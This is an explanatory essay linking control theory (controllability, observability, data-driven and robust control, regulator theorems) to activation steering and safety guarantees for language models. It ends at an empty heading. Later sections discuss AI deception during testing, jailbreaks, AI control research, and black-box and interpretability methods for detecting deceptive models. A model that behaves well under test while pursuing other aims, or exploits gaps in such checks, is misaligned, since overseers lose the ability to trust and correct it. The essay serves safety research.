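# Can AI systems be reliably controlled without identifying their internal representations?

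## What it means to control, observe and identify a system

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with making a system behave as desired by choosing its inputs. Its textbook problems are physical, such as holding an aircraft at a set altitude or a chemical reactor at a set temperature. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied its concepts to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers can shift what such a model writes by rewording its prompt or by adding numbers to the quantities it computes internally, often without knowing what those quantities represent. Whether anyone can rely on such control for safety is in dispute. Some think limits on behavior are enough, others think a controller needs a model of the internals, and others think a numerical model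 is enough even if nobody can interpret it.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the underlying question in 1960, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*: "how much information is needed to achieve a desired type of control". He began his answer by distinguishing whether inputs can change a system's internal state from whether an outsider can work out that state from measurements.

### Plant, input, state and output

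Engineers call the system being controlled the plant. Kalman's examples are a car, an airplane and a chemical reactor. The inputs are whatever an operator can change, such as the angle of a car's steering wheel, and the outputs are whatever instruments can read directly, such as its speed. The state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines the plant's future behavior. For a body moving under known forces, the state is its position and momentum, and how it reached them doesn't affect its later motion.

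The simplest useful case is a linear plant that moves in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state (a list of n numbers), u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A determines how the state changes without any input, B determines how the input affects the state, and C determines which combinations of the state variables are measured. In open-loop control, the operator fixes all the inputs in advance. With feedback, a rule computes each input from the measurements so far, so an unexpected measurement at one step changes the next input.

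A plant is controllable if suitable inputs can move its state from any value to any other in a finite time. Starting from zero, the state after n steps is a weighted sum of the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and the operator picks the weights. The plant is therefore controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that its columns span n independent directions. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese prove in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that taking more than n steps never adds a direction. They call controllability as defined here "reachability", and use "controllability" for the ability to bring every state to zero. The two properties are equivalent whenever A is invertible, as it is in the examples below.

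A plant is observable if the record of inputs and outputs determines the state. An operator who knows the inputs can subtract their effect from the outputs, leaving Cx(0), then CAx(0), then CA²x(0), and so on. Dahleh and colleagues stack the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ and show that the plant is observable exactly when the stack has rank n. If the rank is lower, at least two different starting states produce identical outputs forever, whichever inputs the operator applies to both.

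### Neither property implies the other

Suppose a plant's state has two components that do not affect each other. Without input, the first halves and the second grows by 20 percent at each step, so A = diag(0.5, 1.2). The two versions below differ only in where the input enters and what the sensor measures.

| | Hidden-growth plant | Unsteerable-growth plant |
|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 1): the input pushes both components | (1, 0): the input pushes only the shrinking one |
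| C | (1, 0): the sensor reads only the shrinking one | (1, 1): the sensor reads the sum of both |
| Columns of [B, AB] | (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.2): rank 2, controllable | (1, 0) and (0.5, 0): rank 1, not controllable |
| Rows C and CA | (1, 0) and (0.5, 0): rank 1, not observable | (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.2): rank 2, observable |

In the hidden-growth plant, an operator who starts from (0, 0) can reach any state in two steps. For instance, inputs of 10 and then −5 lead to (0, 7). With no further input, the sensor keeps reading zero while the second component grows to 8.4, then 10.1, and passes 40 at the tenth step.

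The unsteerable-growth plant has the opposite problem: the operator can calculate the exact size of the growing component but cannot change it. For example, if the input is off and the sensor reads 3 and then 2.9, solving two equations in two unknowns gives a starting state of (1, 2).

*Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) gives a simple test for both properties when a system's components evolve separately and at different rates. A row of zeros in B marks a component that the input cannot affect, and a column of zeros in C marks one that the output does not show. Gilbert worked in continuous time, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals, Systems and Inference* (2018) gives the same rule for plants that move in steps. Any such plant splits into four parts, according to whether each is controllable, observable, both or neither, and only the part that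 is both affects how outputs respond to inputs. Gilbert warned that the other three may contain "hidden instabilities", which matter once a large enough failure occurs or the linear equations stop holding.

Kalman proved that a plant is controllable exactly when its dual is observable. The dual is a different plant, formed in today's notation by transposing A and swapping B and C. The two plants in the table are each other's duals. Duality therefore turns a theorem about controllability into one about observability, but it gives no reason to expect both properties in the same plant.

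Often an operator cares only about the output. A system is output controllable if suitable inputs can bring its output to any desired value, whatever the state does. This is a weaker requirement than controllability as long as the outputs do not duplicate each other (no input can make two perfect gauges on the same pipe show different readings). The unsteerable-growth plant is output controllable, since one input can set the sum of its components to any value. But to hold that sum at zero, the input must keep the first component equal to minus the second, which requires the input to grow by 20 percent a step. Both components then grow without bound while the output stays at zero.

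Observability also has a weaker form, called detectability. A plant is detectable if any part of its state that cannot be observed dies out by itself. If the hidden component had a factor of 0.8 instead of 1.2, an error of 1 in the operator's estimate of it would shrink to about 0.11 in ten steps, and the lack of a sensor would hardly matter. With 1.2, the same error grows to 6.2 in ten steps and to 237 in thirty, so the hidden-growth plant is not detectable. Without a sensor, the operator can still calculate the effect of every input she applies, but she cannot recover the hidden component's starting value.

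### The separation principle is something else

The "separation principle" in control engineering concerns the design of controllers, though its name may suggest the independence of the two properties. When a controller has only the output to work from, Dahleh and colleagues build it in two stages. An observer estimates the state from the plant's inputs and outputs, and a regulator then acts on that estimate as if it were the state itself.

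The observer runs a copy of the plant's equations and corrects it at each step by a matrix L times the gap between actual and predicted output. The error e in its state estimate then follows e(t+1) = (A − LC)e(t). The regulator sets the input to −K times the estimate. For a linear plant, the growth and decay rates of the whole loop are those of A − BK and A − LC, so engineers can choose K and L independently.

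This works only if a suitable L exists. In the hidden-growth plant, A − LC keeps the factor 1.2 for every L, because the entry of C that multiplies the growing state is zero. Engineers can use the separation principle to combine an estimator with a regulator when both are possible, but it does not justify regulating without estimating. The principle does not hold in general for nonlinear plants, such as language models. Even for linear plants, it guarantees stability only if the equations are correct, with no set tolerance for errors in them.

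### A language model as the plant

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) formalized the translation in *What's the Magic Word?*. Their state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. At each step the operator either appends a token or leaves the input empty, in which case the model draws the next token from the probabilities it has computed. The output is the last few tokens. In this framework, a prompt is a series of inputs. The set-up differs from the textbook one because tokens are discrete, the state gets longer with every step, and the operator and model take turns writing to it.

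Tokens can serve as the state only while prompts are the only input. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Fixed weights determine the activations from the tokens, so anyone with the text and the weights can recompute them. Once somebody changes the activations directly, the text no longer determines them. Models also store part of their earlier computation and reuse it for later tokens, so a change made at one token can affect the processing of later ones. When activations can be changed directly, the state therefore has to include them as well as the context.

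The reachable set from a given starting point contains every output that some allowed input can produce. Bhargava and colleagues call a model "output controllable" if, from every starting text, that set contains every possible sequence of tokens, including gibberish. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) considers only meaningful sentences and requires just one starting point for each, but the model must reach the sentence from there almost surely. Both definitions concern outputs and require no control over the activations. A model that met either definition would not be safe, because the right prompt could make it write any harmful text.

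The equations above omit a distinction that matters for safety. In *Introduction to Feedback Control*, Beard, McLain and colleagues give a plant two outputs, one that the sensors measure and one that the controller should drive to a target, which may not be measured. These are usually called the measured output and the performance output. For a language model, the measured output is the text, or a classifier's score for the text. The performance output is harm, such as whether the code contains a backdoor or the medical advice injures somebody. A developer who logs every token and every activation has complete access to the state but may still have no way to determine harm from it. If the growing component of the hidden-growth plant is the performance output, a controller can keep the measured output exactly on target and still fail entirely to control the performance output.

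### How activation steering works

Activation steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. The common method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, for example requests that the model refuses and similar requests that it answers. The developer runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer, often at the last token of each prompt, and averages them for each set. The difference between the averages is the steering vector, v. When the model is later used, extra code replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, typically at every token, and the remaining layers compute from the altered value. α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction.

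Nobody needs to know what v represents to do this. The vector captures whatever differed on average between the two sets. Ideally that is mostly refusal, but it also includes any other difference, such as topic, length or tone. With a fixed α, the method is also open-loop control, because it adds the same αv whether or not steering is needed.

Some newer methods set the strength case by case. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), the task is to switch a model between languages with different scripts. The measured output is unusually clean because a single token shows which language the model is writing. The method picks α for each input so that the altered activation lands inside a "basin", a region of activation space like those the paper maps around each language.

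*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses true feedback, in the form of a proportional-integral controller. This type of controller is standard in industrial control and bases its correction on the present error and the sum of past errors. On a linear model of the response to steering, it is provably stable for an explicit range of gains, and the integral part reduces the offset that would otherwise remain. The proof applies only to the linear model, so experiments are needed to show how closely a real network follows it.

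### Three things that "identify" can mean

In control engineering, identifying a system means recovering its equations from data. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that, for a linear system, experiments that start from rest and compare outputs with inputs determine only the part that is both controllable and observable. When the system's coefficients are constant, the experiments determine that part only up to a change of coordinates, so another choice of state variables, with matching matrices, would have produced the same data.

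This approach can miss much of a system. When either plant in the table starts from rest and receives a single unit pulse, its output is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. The one-component plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), with y = x, gives the same output from rest for that pulse and every other input sequence. It predicts the measured response without error but has no growing component.

Researchers who say they have identified a representation inside a language model may mean only that they have a model that predicts. Others may mean that they have found a unique causal direction, the only direction in activation space along which movement produces the behavior in question. Successful steering along a direction does not establish that it is unique. For example, adding (1, 0) to the state of the hidden-growth plant has the same effect on the sensor at every later step as adding (1, 5), but adding (1,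 5) also puts 5 into the component that grows.

The most ambitious claim is to have found a human-readable meaning, a label such as "refusal" or "suspects a test" that lets a person predict what the model will do in untested situations. A cause and a label can each be found without the other. A direction in the model's activations may reliably produce a behavior that has no name, and a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, may detect a named property that the model doesn't use.

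The usual order of difficulty doesn't hold for language models. An engineer working with an unfamiliar reactor has to estimate A, B and C from data, whereas a language model's developer knows every weight exactly. She can run the model on any prompt with any change to its activations, and she can compute its Jacobian, the matrix of first-order effects that small activation changes have on later activations or outputs. Apart from the randomness in sampling tokens, she therefore has a predictive model with essentially no error. She still lacks the other two kinds of identification, because knowing the weights doesn't single out a direction or attach a label to it.

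Even as prediction, it has practical limits. She has to run each prompt to learn what the model does with it, and there are far too many prompts to run. Once the model is deployed, the loop also includes users and outside software, for which she has no weights. An outsider who can reach the model only through its text interface has none of these advantages.

### What "reliably" can mean

The strongest kind of reliability is a worst-case guarantee, which covers every starting state and every disturbance within a stated class. Robust control, which designs one controller for a whole range of possible plants, aims to prove such guarantees. Bhargava and colleagues prove a worst-case result about self-attention, the component through which tokens exchange information in today's standard language models. From the weight matrices of a single attention head, they compute an upper bound on the outputs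 that someone who controls only part of the input can produce, whatever they choose for that part. The bound applies to one head, but a model contains many, with other components between them.

A statistical guarantee limits the probability of failure on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Bhargava and colleagues define one such measure, k-ε controllability. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset if some prompt of at most k tokens reaches the target for all but at most a fraction ε of the dataset's pairs of starting text and target. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for testing the controllability of language models and image generators, derives "probably approximately correct" bounds for estimating the reachable set from a finite number of trials, with a stated error and confidence.

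The simplest case of such reasoning requires no special tools. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent, but only on inputs drawn in the same way as those 300. An attacker searching for a prompt that fails is not drawing inputs at random, so this bound is of little use for predicting whether the attacker will succeed.

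Merely empirical reliability is a success rate measured in tests, which may not hold outside them. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from the Wikitext dataset and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a model rank the true next token as most likely. They succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on a panel of models that included Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, all small and old by current standards. Each success proves that a prompt can reach the target token, but a better search might have succeeded where this one failed, so 97 percent is a lower bound on the share of targets that prompts can reach in these models. Showing that a model will never produce a certain output requires an upper bound on what prompts can do.

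## The view that control needs bounds on behavior, not knowledge of internals

On this view, keeping a system's behavior within limits is enough for safety, because a system harms people through what it does. An upper bound on what a system can output concerns only its inputs and outputs, so it can hold whatever the system's activations mean, even if they mean nothing a person could name. Control engineering supports this view, because engineers have long controlled machines they could not fully describe.

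### The same behavior from different internals

Take a plant with two components that shrink at different rates. The input pushes both equally, and the sensor reads their sum:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.8x₂(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

An engineer could equally well describe this plant by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂:

s(t+1) = 0.65s(t) − 0.15d(t) + 2u(t)

d(t+1) = −0.15s(t) + 0.65d(t)

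y(t) = s(t)

In the x description, the input reaches both components, and neither component affects the other. In the s and d description, the input reaches only one component directly, and each component affects the other. Starting from rest, the two descriptions give the same outputs for every input sequence. For example, a single unit pulse produces the outputs 2, 1.3 and 0.89 in both.

The same holds for any invertible matrix T. Writing x = Tz replaces A, B and C with T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT. The plant's response to a pulse is the sequence CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, and in the new coordinates every T cancels with an adjacent T⁻¹. *Kalman canonical form*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Lall, carries out this cancellation for the transfer function, C(sI − A)⁻¹B, which describes the plant's whole response from rest. A controller that computes the plant's inputs from its past outputs therefore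 works equally well whichever description is "right".

Lall also extends the four-part split from the previous section to every linear plant. He builds a basis for the state space in four steps: the directions that inputs can reach but the output doesn't show, the remaining reachable directions, the remaining unobservable ones, and whatever is left. In this basis, known as the Kalman decomposition, enough entries of A, B and C are zero that the transfer function depends only on the block that is both reachable and observable.

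A minimal realization is a state-space model with the fewest states that can produce a given transfer function. Lall proves that a model is minimal exactly when it is controllable and observable. The proof multiplies the stack of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ by the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]. Every entry of the product comes from the pulse response, so all models with the same input-output behavior give the same product. If a model with n states is controllable and observable, the product has rank n, and a model with fewer states would give a product of lower rank.

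This lets an engineer count the states that matter from outputs alone. For the plant above, the product is the table with rows (2, 1.3) and (1.3, 0.89). Its determinant is 0.09, which is not zero, so the plant needs two states. For the hidden-growth plant of the previous section, the rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). The determinant is zero and the rank is one, because the growing component does not appear in the pulse response.

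A neural network's internals can similarly change without affecting its output. Wherever one linear map feeds directly into another, a developer can multiply the first by an invertible matrix and the second by its inverse. This changes the activations between them and the vector she would have to add there to steer the model, but not the text the model produces.

This argument shows that a controller of outputs can do without the internal representation, but not that nobody can find one. It does rule out reading a privileged set of internal variables off a system's behavior. According to MIT course notes, however, the part of a system that is both reachable and observable is unique up to a change of coordinates, so its growth and decay rates are the same in every minimal description. Behavioral data can therefore reveal a good deal about internal dynamics, though nothing about meaning. A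 language model's developer also has the weights, and the network's nonlinear steps often act on each number separately, which ties the computation to particular coordinates.

Certifying each part by its behavior also doesn't guarantee that the parts will behave well once connected. Gilbert proved that two systems can each be controllable and observable while the chain formed from them is not. Suppose one stage turns its input u into v(t) = u(t) − 1.2u(t−1), and the next follows w(t+1) = 1.2w(t) + v(t). From rest, the chain just repeats its input one step late. But if w starts out wrong by 0.01, the error grows by 20 percent a step and no input to the chain can alter it. Developers who connect a model to tools and to other models face the same problem.

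### Computing a controller from recordings

The Belgian mathematician Jan Willems went further and defined a system as the set of input-output records it can produce, with no mention of a state. Even controllability can be defined this way. *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems* (Faulwasser, Ou and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system is controllable if it can switch from any of its possible trajectories to any other after some delay. For a linear system with n states, a delay of n steps is enough.

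In 2005 Willems and his co-workers proved the result that engineers now call the fundamental lemma. It has these conditions:

- The plant is linear, and its equations do not change over time.
- The plant is controllable.
- The recorded input varies enough. If an engineer writes every stretch of L + n consecutive inputs as a column of a matrix, the rows of that matrix must be linearly independent.

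Under these conditions, a sequence of L inputs and outputs is possible for the plant exactly when it is a weighted sum of length-L stretches of the recording. The engineer needs an upper bound on n, the number of states, to know that her input varied enough. A bound that is too high only requires a longer recording.

The plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), with y = x, shows how this yields a controller. Suppose that the operator knows the plant has one state but doesn't know the number 0.5. Starting from rest, she applies the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and records the outputs 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1.125. This input varies enough for L = 2. Two of the recorded stretches are:

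- inputs (1, 0) with outputs (0, 1)
- inputs (0, 0) with outputs (1, 0.5)

Later the output is 2, and she wants it to be 0 at the next step. She looks for weights that give the outputs (2, 0) and finds −1 for the upper stretch and 2 for the lower one. The same weights give the inputs (−1, 0), so she applies −1. The output goes to 0, since 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, although she never estimated the 0.5.

Data-driven predictive control, described in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), repeats this calculation at every step with longer stretches. A program chooses the weights so that the beginning of the combined stretch matches the latest measurements, which fixes the current state without a separate estimate. It then picks the remaining future that best meets the control objective while keeping inputs and outputs within their limits. The controller applies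 the first input of that plan, takes a new measurement and starts again.

Schoellig and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target position, measuring only its position. The vehicle has two states and one input, and the program used four past steps and planned twenty ahead, so the lemma requires at least 2 × (20 + 4 + 2) − 1 = 51 samples. On flat ground, the program had no solution with a much smaller recording. With 51 samples, the controller matched one that had the exact equations, and more data did not improve it.

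An engineer could also use recordings this rich to identify the plant, so it is fair to object that they amount to a model of it. In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) therefore asked whether anyone could build a controller from data too poor for identification, and showed that this is possible for stabilization. In one of their examples, an unstable plant has two state components and one input, and the data consist of three measurements of the state and the two inputs applied between them. Infinitely many plants fit these data, including some in which the input pushes the first component in the opposite direction. But the feedback rule u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ stabilizes all of them, and the resulting loops are identical because the unknown terms cancel.

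This is possible because the recorded inputs are exactly those the rule would have chosen. The recording therefore shows what the rule does from two independent states, and because the system is linear, the result extends to every other state. The engineer knows that this rule works, but not whether any other rule would.

It would be hard to find a better theorem for the behavioral view than this one, which gives provable control where identification is impossible.

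The theorem assumes that the engineer measures the whole state without noise, and it covers only stabilization. Van Waarde and colleagues show that finding the optimal controller in the standard linear-quadratic problem takes essentially the same data as identification. To conclude that a plant without inputs is stable, an engineer needs data that fit only one plant. Evaluating whether a model is safe as it stands resembles this last problem more than it resembles stabilization.

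All these results rest on the principle, stated in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), that a conclusion about the true system is justified only if it holds for every system that fits the data. For control, a single controller must also work for all of those systems. Van Waarde and colleagues give the example of the system x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) after a single observation that gives no information about the value of a. For each value of a, some feedback rule stabilizes the system, but no single rule works for every value.

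### Noise and nonlinearity

With noise, the recorded stretches no longer exactly match possible futures. Engineers therefore allow small mismatches, but penalize both the mismatches and large weights. When Schoellig and colleagues moved their vehicle to bumpy ground and added measurement noise, the controller needed more data and never eliminated the error. With well-chosen penalties, it performed almost as well as a controller that used the flat-ground equations, which were wrong for that terrain.

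The lemma's pass-or-fail test of the input is part of the difficulty, because an input can pass while barely varying in some direction. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) replaces the test with a lower bound on how much the data vary in each direction, and finds that directions that are easier to reach get richer data. It still lists noise and nonlinearity as open problems. Engineers have since proved stability for some noisy cases by assuming a bound on the noise. But *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) reports that, in the setting it studies and without prior knowledge of a system's structure, only noiseless data can establish controllability or stability for every system that fits the data.

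Faulwasser and colleagues list versions of the lemma for particular classes of nonlinear plants, such as bilinear systems and systems with polynomial nonlinearities. To use these versions, an engineer has to know which class the plant belongs to, and often which nonlinear functions appear in its equations. Another approach keeps replacing the recorded data with fresh data, so that the recording serves as a local linear approximation. A language model is strongly nonlinear, picks discrete tokens at random and has a state that grows with the text, and none of the listed methods clearly covers it. The lemma is therefore evidence that a guarantee doesn't require interpreting the internals, but it provides no guarantee for language models.

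### Guarantees for a whole range of plants

Robust control starts from an uncertainty set, a stated collection of systems, any of which might be the one being controlled. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. Under the small-gain condition, a basic tool of robust control, two stable systems that feed each other form a stable loop if the product of their gains, p, is below 1. A disturbance of size 1 has size at most p after one trip around the loop, at most p² after two, and so on, so the total is at most 1/(1 − p).

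Engineers put what they know into one system and what they don't know into another. Only the size of the unknown part matters, so it can be nonlinear and have any internal structure.

Suppose a developer scores some behavior of a model, such as how cautious its medical answers are, and the score depends on the steering strength a:

y = y₀ + g·a

She wants the score to be r. After each round she raises a by k(r − y), which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − gk. She doesn't know g but has reason to believe it is between 0.5 and 2, and she chooses k = 0.8.

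| True g | Error multiplied each round by | Gap of 0.6 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.05 |
| 2.5 | −1 | −0.6, and it never settles |
| −0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

For any g in her range, each round shrinks the error to at most 60 percent of its previous size. The small-gain condition gives the same figure when g is split into a known part of 1.25 and an unknown part of at most 0.75 in either direction. The known part alone would remove the error in one round, and the unknown part leaves at most 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of it.

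The developer needs to know the sign and range of g, but not its cause. The vector might work through refusal, tone or something nobody has thought of. The response can also be nonlinear, as long as each extra unit of steering raises the score by between 0.5 and 2. If y₀ drifts by up to 0.02 between rounds, the error still settles to within 0.02/(1 − 0.6) = 0.05. This is an example of input-to-state stability, which Schoellig and colleagues define as the error staying below the sum of a term that decays to zero and a term set by the largest disturbance.

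But if g is −0.5, the error grows by 40 percent a round, because each correction pushes the wrong way. No fixed k works for both g = 0.5 and g = −0.5. The developer could try a small step first to learn the sign, but that helps only if the sign stays the same on later prompts, and steering vectors push the model's behavior the wrong way on some prompts. An optimal design doesn't guarantee a safety margin either, as the engineer John Doyle showed with a counterexample in 1978.

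### Guards around an agent

When a language model runs commands or spends money, one can also treat it as a controller that proposes inputs to the plant, which is the computer system or the bank account. Schoellig and colleagues describe safety filters, which treat the controller as a black box. They check each proposed input and, if it would take the plant out of a safe set of states, change it as little as possible.

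One type of filter uses a function b of the plant's state that is positive or zero exactly when the state is safe. The filter blocks any input that would make b fall too fast, for example by more than half in one step. If b is the money left in an agent's budget, the agent can never spend more than half of what remains on one purchase, so it can never overdraw, whatever it is trying to do.

Schoellig and colleagues added such a filter to a program that was learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. The cart stayed within its permitted stretch of track, and the program needed fewer trials to learn. But the filter's designer needs a model of how each action affects the system being controlled, and a function b that represents the harm. Both are easy to specify for a budget, but not for a code change that may contain a backdoor.

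### Who argues for black-box methods in AI

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. In AI safety, the debate over them is mostly about deception, where a model behaves well in tests while pursuing something else. Developers now discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, only by running into them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that if developers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

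Interpretability research tries to explain a model's internal computations. The post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, it is "probably better to do it without it", particularly when the aim is to counteract deception.

Nanda (2025) takes a more moderate view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. His view carries weight because he leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and once held the position he criticizes. He accepts that a capable deceiver could fake good behavior, but argues that people who make this point often overlook equally deep problems with interpretability. Networks store many features in overlapping patterns, the tools for separating them make errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may simply have missed it. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability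 as about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioral methods to reach that level for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough.

Nanda lists black-box methods he finds promising. Another model can read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and look for suspicious intent. Developers can edit that reasoning so the model seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it. They can also question many copies of the model separately and compare the answers, or set up situations that tempt a model to reveal its aims.

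Nanda still wants a portfolio of defenses that includes interpretability. In a reply under the post, he limits his claim to interpretability "on its own" as a way to establish that deception is absent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself a convert to probes, which read activations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move away from complete reverse-engineering and cites work by Anthropic in which simple activation steering did better than more complex methods. His position supports steering a model without fully explaining it, but it doesn't support ignoring the internals.

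A commenter under his post takes a position closer to the behavioral view, writing that research on AI control, which aims to keep even a hostile model from doing damage, relies mostly on black-box facts of the form "the AI can't do X". Such a fact is a bound on behavior, and developers have to establish it again for every more capable model.

Another commenter notes that tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both give the same results, but adds that two models with the same safe results on every possible input would both be safe. This is the coordinate argument in everyday terms. It requires the results to match on every possible input, but tests cover only a tiny share of possible prompts. Activation steering also adds a new kind of input. Two models that write identical text for every prompt may react differently to the same added vector, so the equivalence would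 have to cover steering too.

### A justified range and an adequate measurement

The steering example depends on g staying between 0.5 and 2. An aircraft designer can justify such a range from aerodynamics and wind-tunnel tests. A developer who measured g on 300 prompts has a range only for prompts like those. Black-box estimates of a reachable set are limited in the same way, because their guarantees cover only the distribution the trials were drawn from. For a worst-case guarantee, the developer must show that g stays in the range on every prompt, including prompts an attacker has searched for. The behavioral view includes no method for showing this, and doing so may require knowledge of the model's internals.

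Feedback corrects only the error it measures, so the measurement needs its own justification. Suppose the classifier in the example rates every answer 0.1 more cautious than it is. The loop then brings the classifier's score to the target but leaves the true caution 0.1 below it, for every g in the range. Increasing k or running more rounds doesn't help. If the score is an average over many answers, it can also equal the target while a few answers are dangerous.

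## The view that reliable control requires a model of the internals

A developer may want to rely on g keeping its sign on prompts she has never tried, or on a classifier continuing to track harm. More tests of the same kind won't establish either, so some researchers think she needs a model of what happens inside the system. The theorems they can cite, which connect successful control with having a model, mostly concern a model of something other than the system's internals, or one that nobody could read. They have a better argument, specific to AI, that a system can behave well in tests for a reason that no longer applies outside them.

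### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents the best-known but weakest theorem for this view. It concludes that anyone who designs a successful regulator has to build a model of the system, whether they mean to or not.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system produces an event s with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds with an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds when z varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by entropy, which is zero if the outcome never changes.

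Suppose that for some event s the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Its designer could always lower the entropy by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. With only two outcomes, going from a 60/40 split to 70/30 lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each s. If several actions lead to that outcome, the designer can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. The regulator's action is then a function of s, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

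A regulator that ignores s and always does the same thing is a model by that definition, because a constant function is still a function. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives the example of a regulator that copies s to its output. Wentworth also points out that the proof lets the regulator see s perfectly, so the regulator never has to infer the state. The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others may do equally well without being models, and call them "unnecessarily complex".

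Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives data in two batches and can keep only a summary of the first. The second batch determines which problem it has to solve. Similarly, a nurse going off shift has to hand over everything about the patient that might matter, because she doesn't know what will go wrong overnight. If the possible problems are varied enough, the smallest summary that still allows optimal decisions corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of the system's states, given the first batch. The summary is then a model in a serious sense, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is readable, since any one-to-one recoding would work equally well.

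Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead drop Conant and Ashby's assumptions and change what "having a model" means. They start from a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves. An observer can say that an agent in state x "believes" the environment is in one of the states paired with x in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and senses, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model. The model can be trivial, as in their example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so a belief that never changes. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by building a model.

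### A copy of the disturbance, not of the plant

According to the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of outside disturbances, and still does so after moderate changes to the system it controls, must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances.

The steering loop from the previous section shows why. The score is y = y₀ + g·a, where y₀ is an unknown constant, and without steering it falls 0.6 short of the target r. Suppose the developer uses a memoryless rule that sets each new strength a to 0.4 times the gap she has just measured. If g is 1.25, the gap shrinks to 0.4 and stays there. It can't stay at zero, because a gap of zero would switch the steering off.

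Her actual rule adds k(r − y) to the existing strength a. Engineers call this an integrator, because a is a running total of past errors. Once the gap r − y is zero, the rule reduces to a(t+1) = a(t), so the correction stays in place. A constant offset obeys the same equation, y₀(t+1) = y₀(t), so the rule contains the copy of the offset's dynamics that the principle requires. It contains no estimate of g and no description of what the vector acts on. With k = 0.8, it removes the gap for any g between 0 and 2.5.

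A different disturbance needs a different copy. With g = 1.25 and k = 0.8, the integrator does as follows:

| How y₀ behaves | Gap the integrator leaves | What the controller lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0 | Nothing |
| Falls by 0.02 every round | 0.02 | A second running total, to track the slope |
| Alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below a fixed level | 0.2 | A component that changes sign every round |

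In the last case the integrator doubles the disturbance, because each correction arrives just as the offset reverses.

The internal model principle shows that perfect control requires a model of the outside disturbances acting on the plant, the system being controlled. For a language model, those disturbances are its users and the drift of a long conversation. Attackers don't fit the theory, because they read the language model's answers and adapt, while the principle assumes that the environment receives no input from the controller or the plant (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*). The principle also concerns perfect cancellation of disturbances, and safety often requires only that the error stay within a bound. The steering loop already bounds the error from slow drift without a model of the drift.

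The nonlinear version gives the view some support. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), engineers can build a regulator with an internal model for a nonlinear plant if several conditions hold. One of them is that the plant's zero dynamics are stable, meaning that any internal quantities that still change while the output is held exactly on target must not grow. The unsteerable-growth plant fails this condition because holding its output at zero makes both of its components grow without bound. A controller can hold an output on target without using any information about the internals, but to be sure that this is safe, somebody needs to know whether the internal quantities stay bounded, though not what they mean.

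### Agents that can reach many goals

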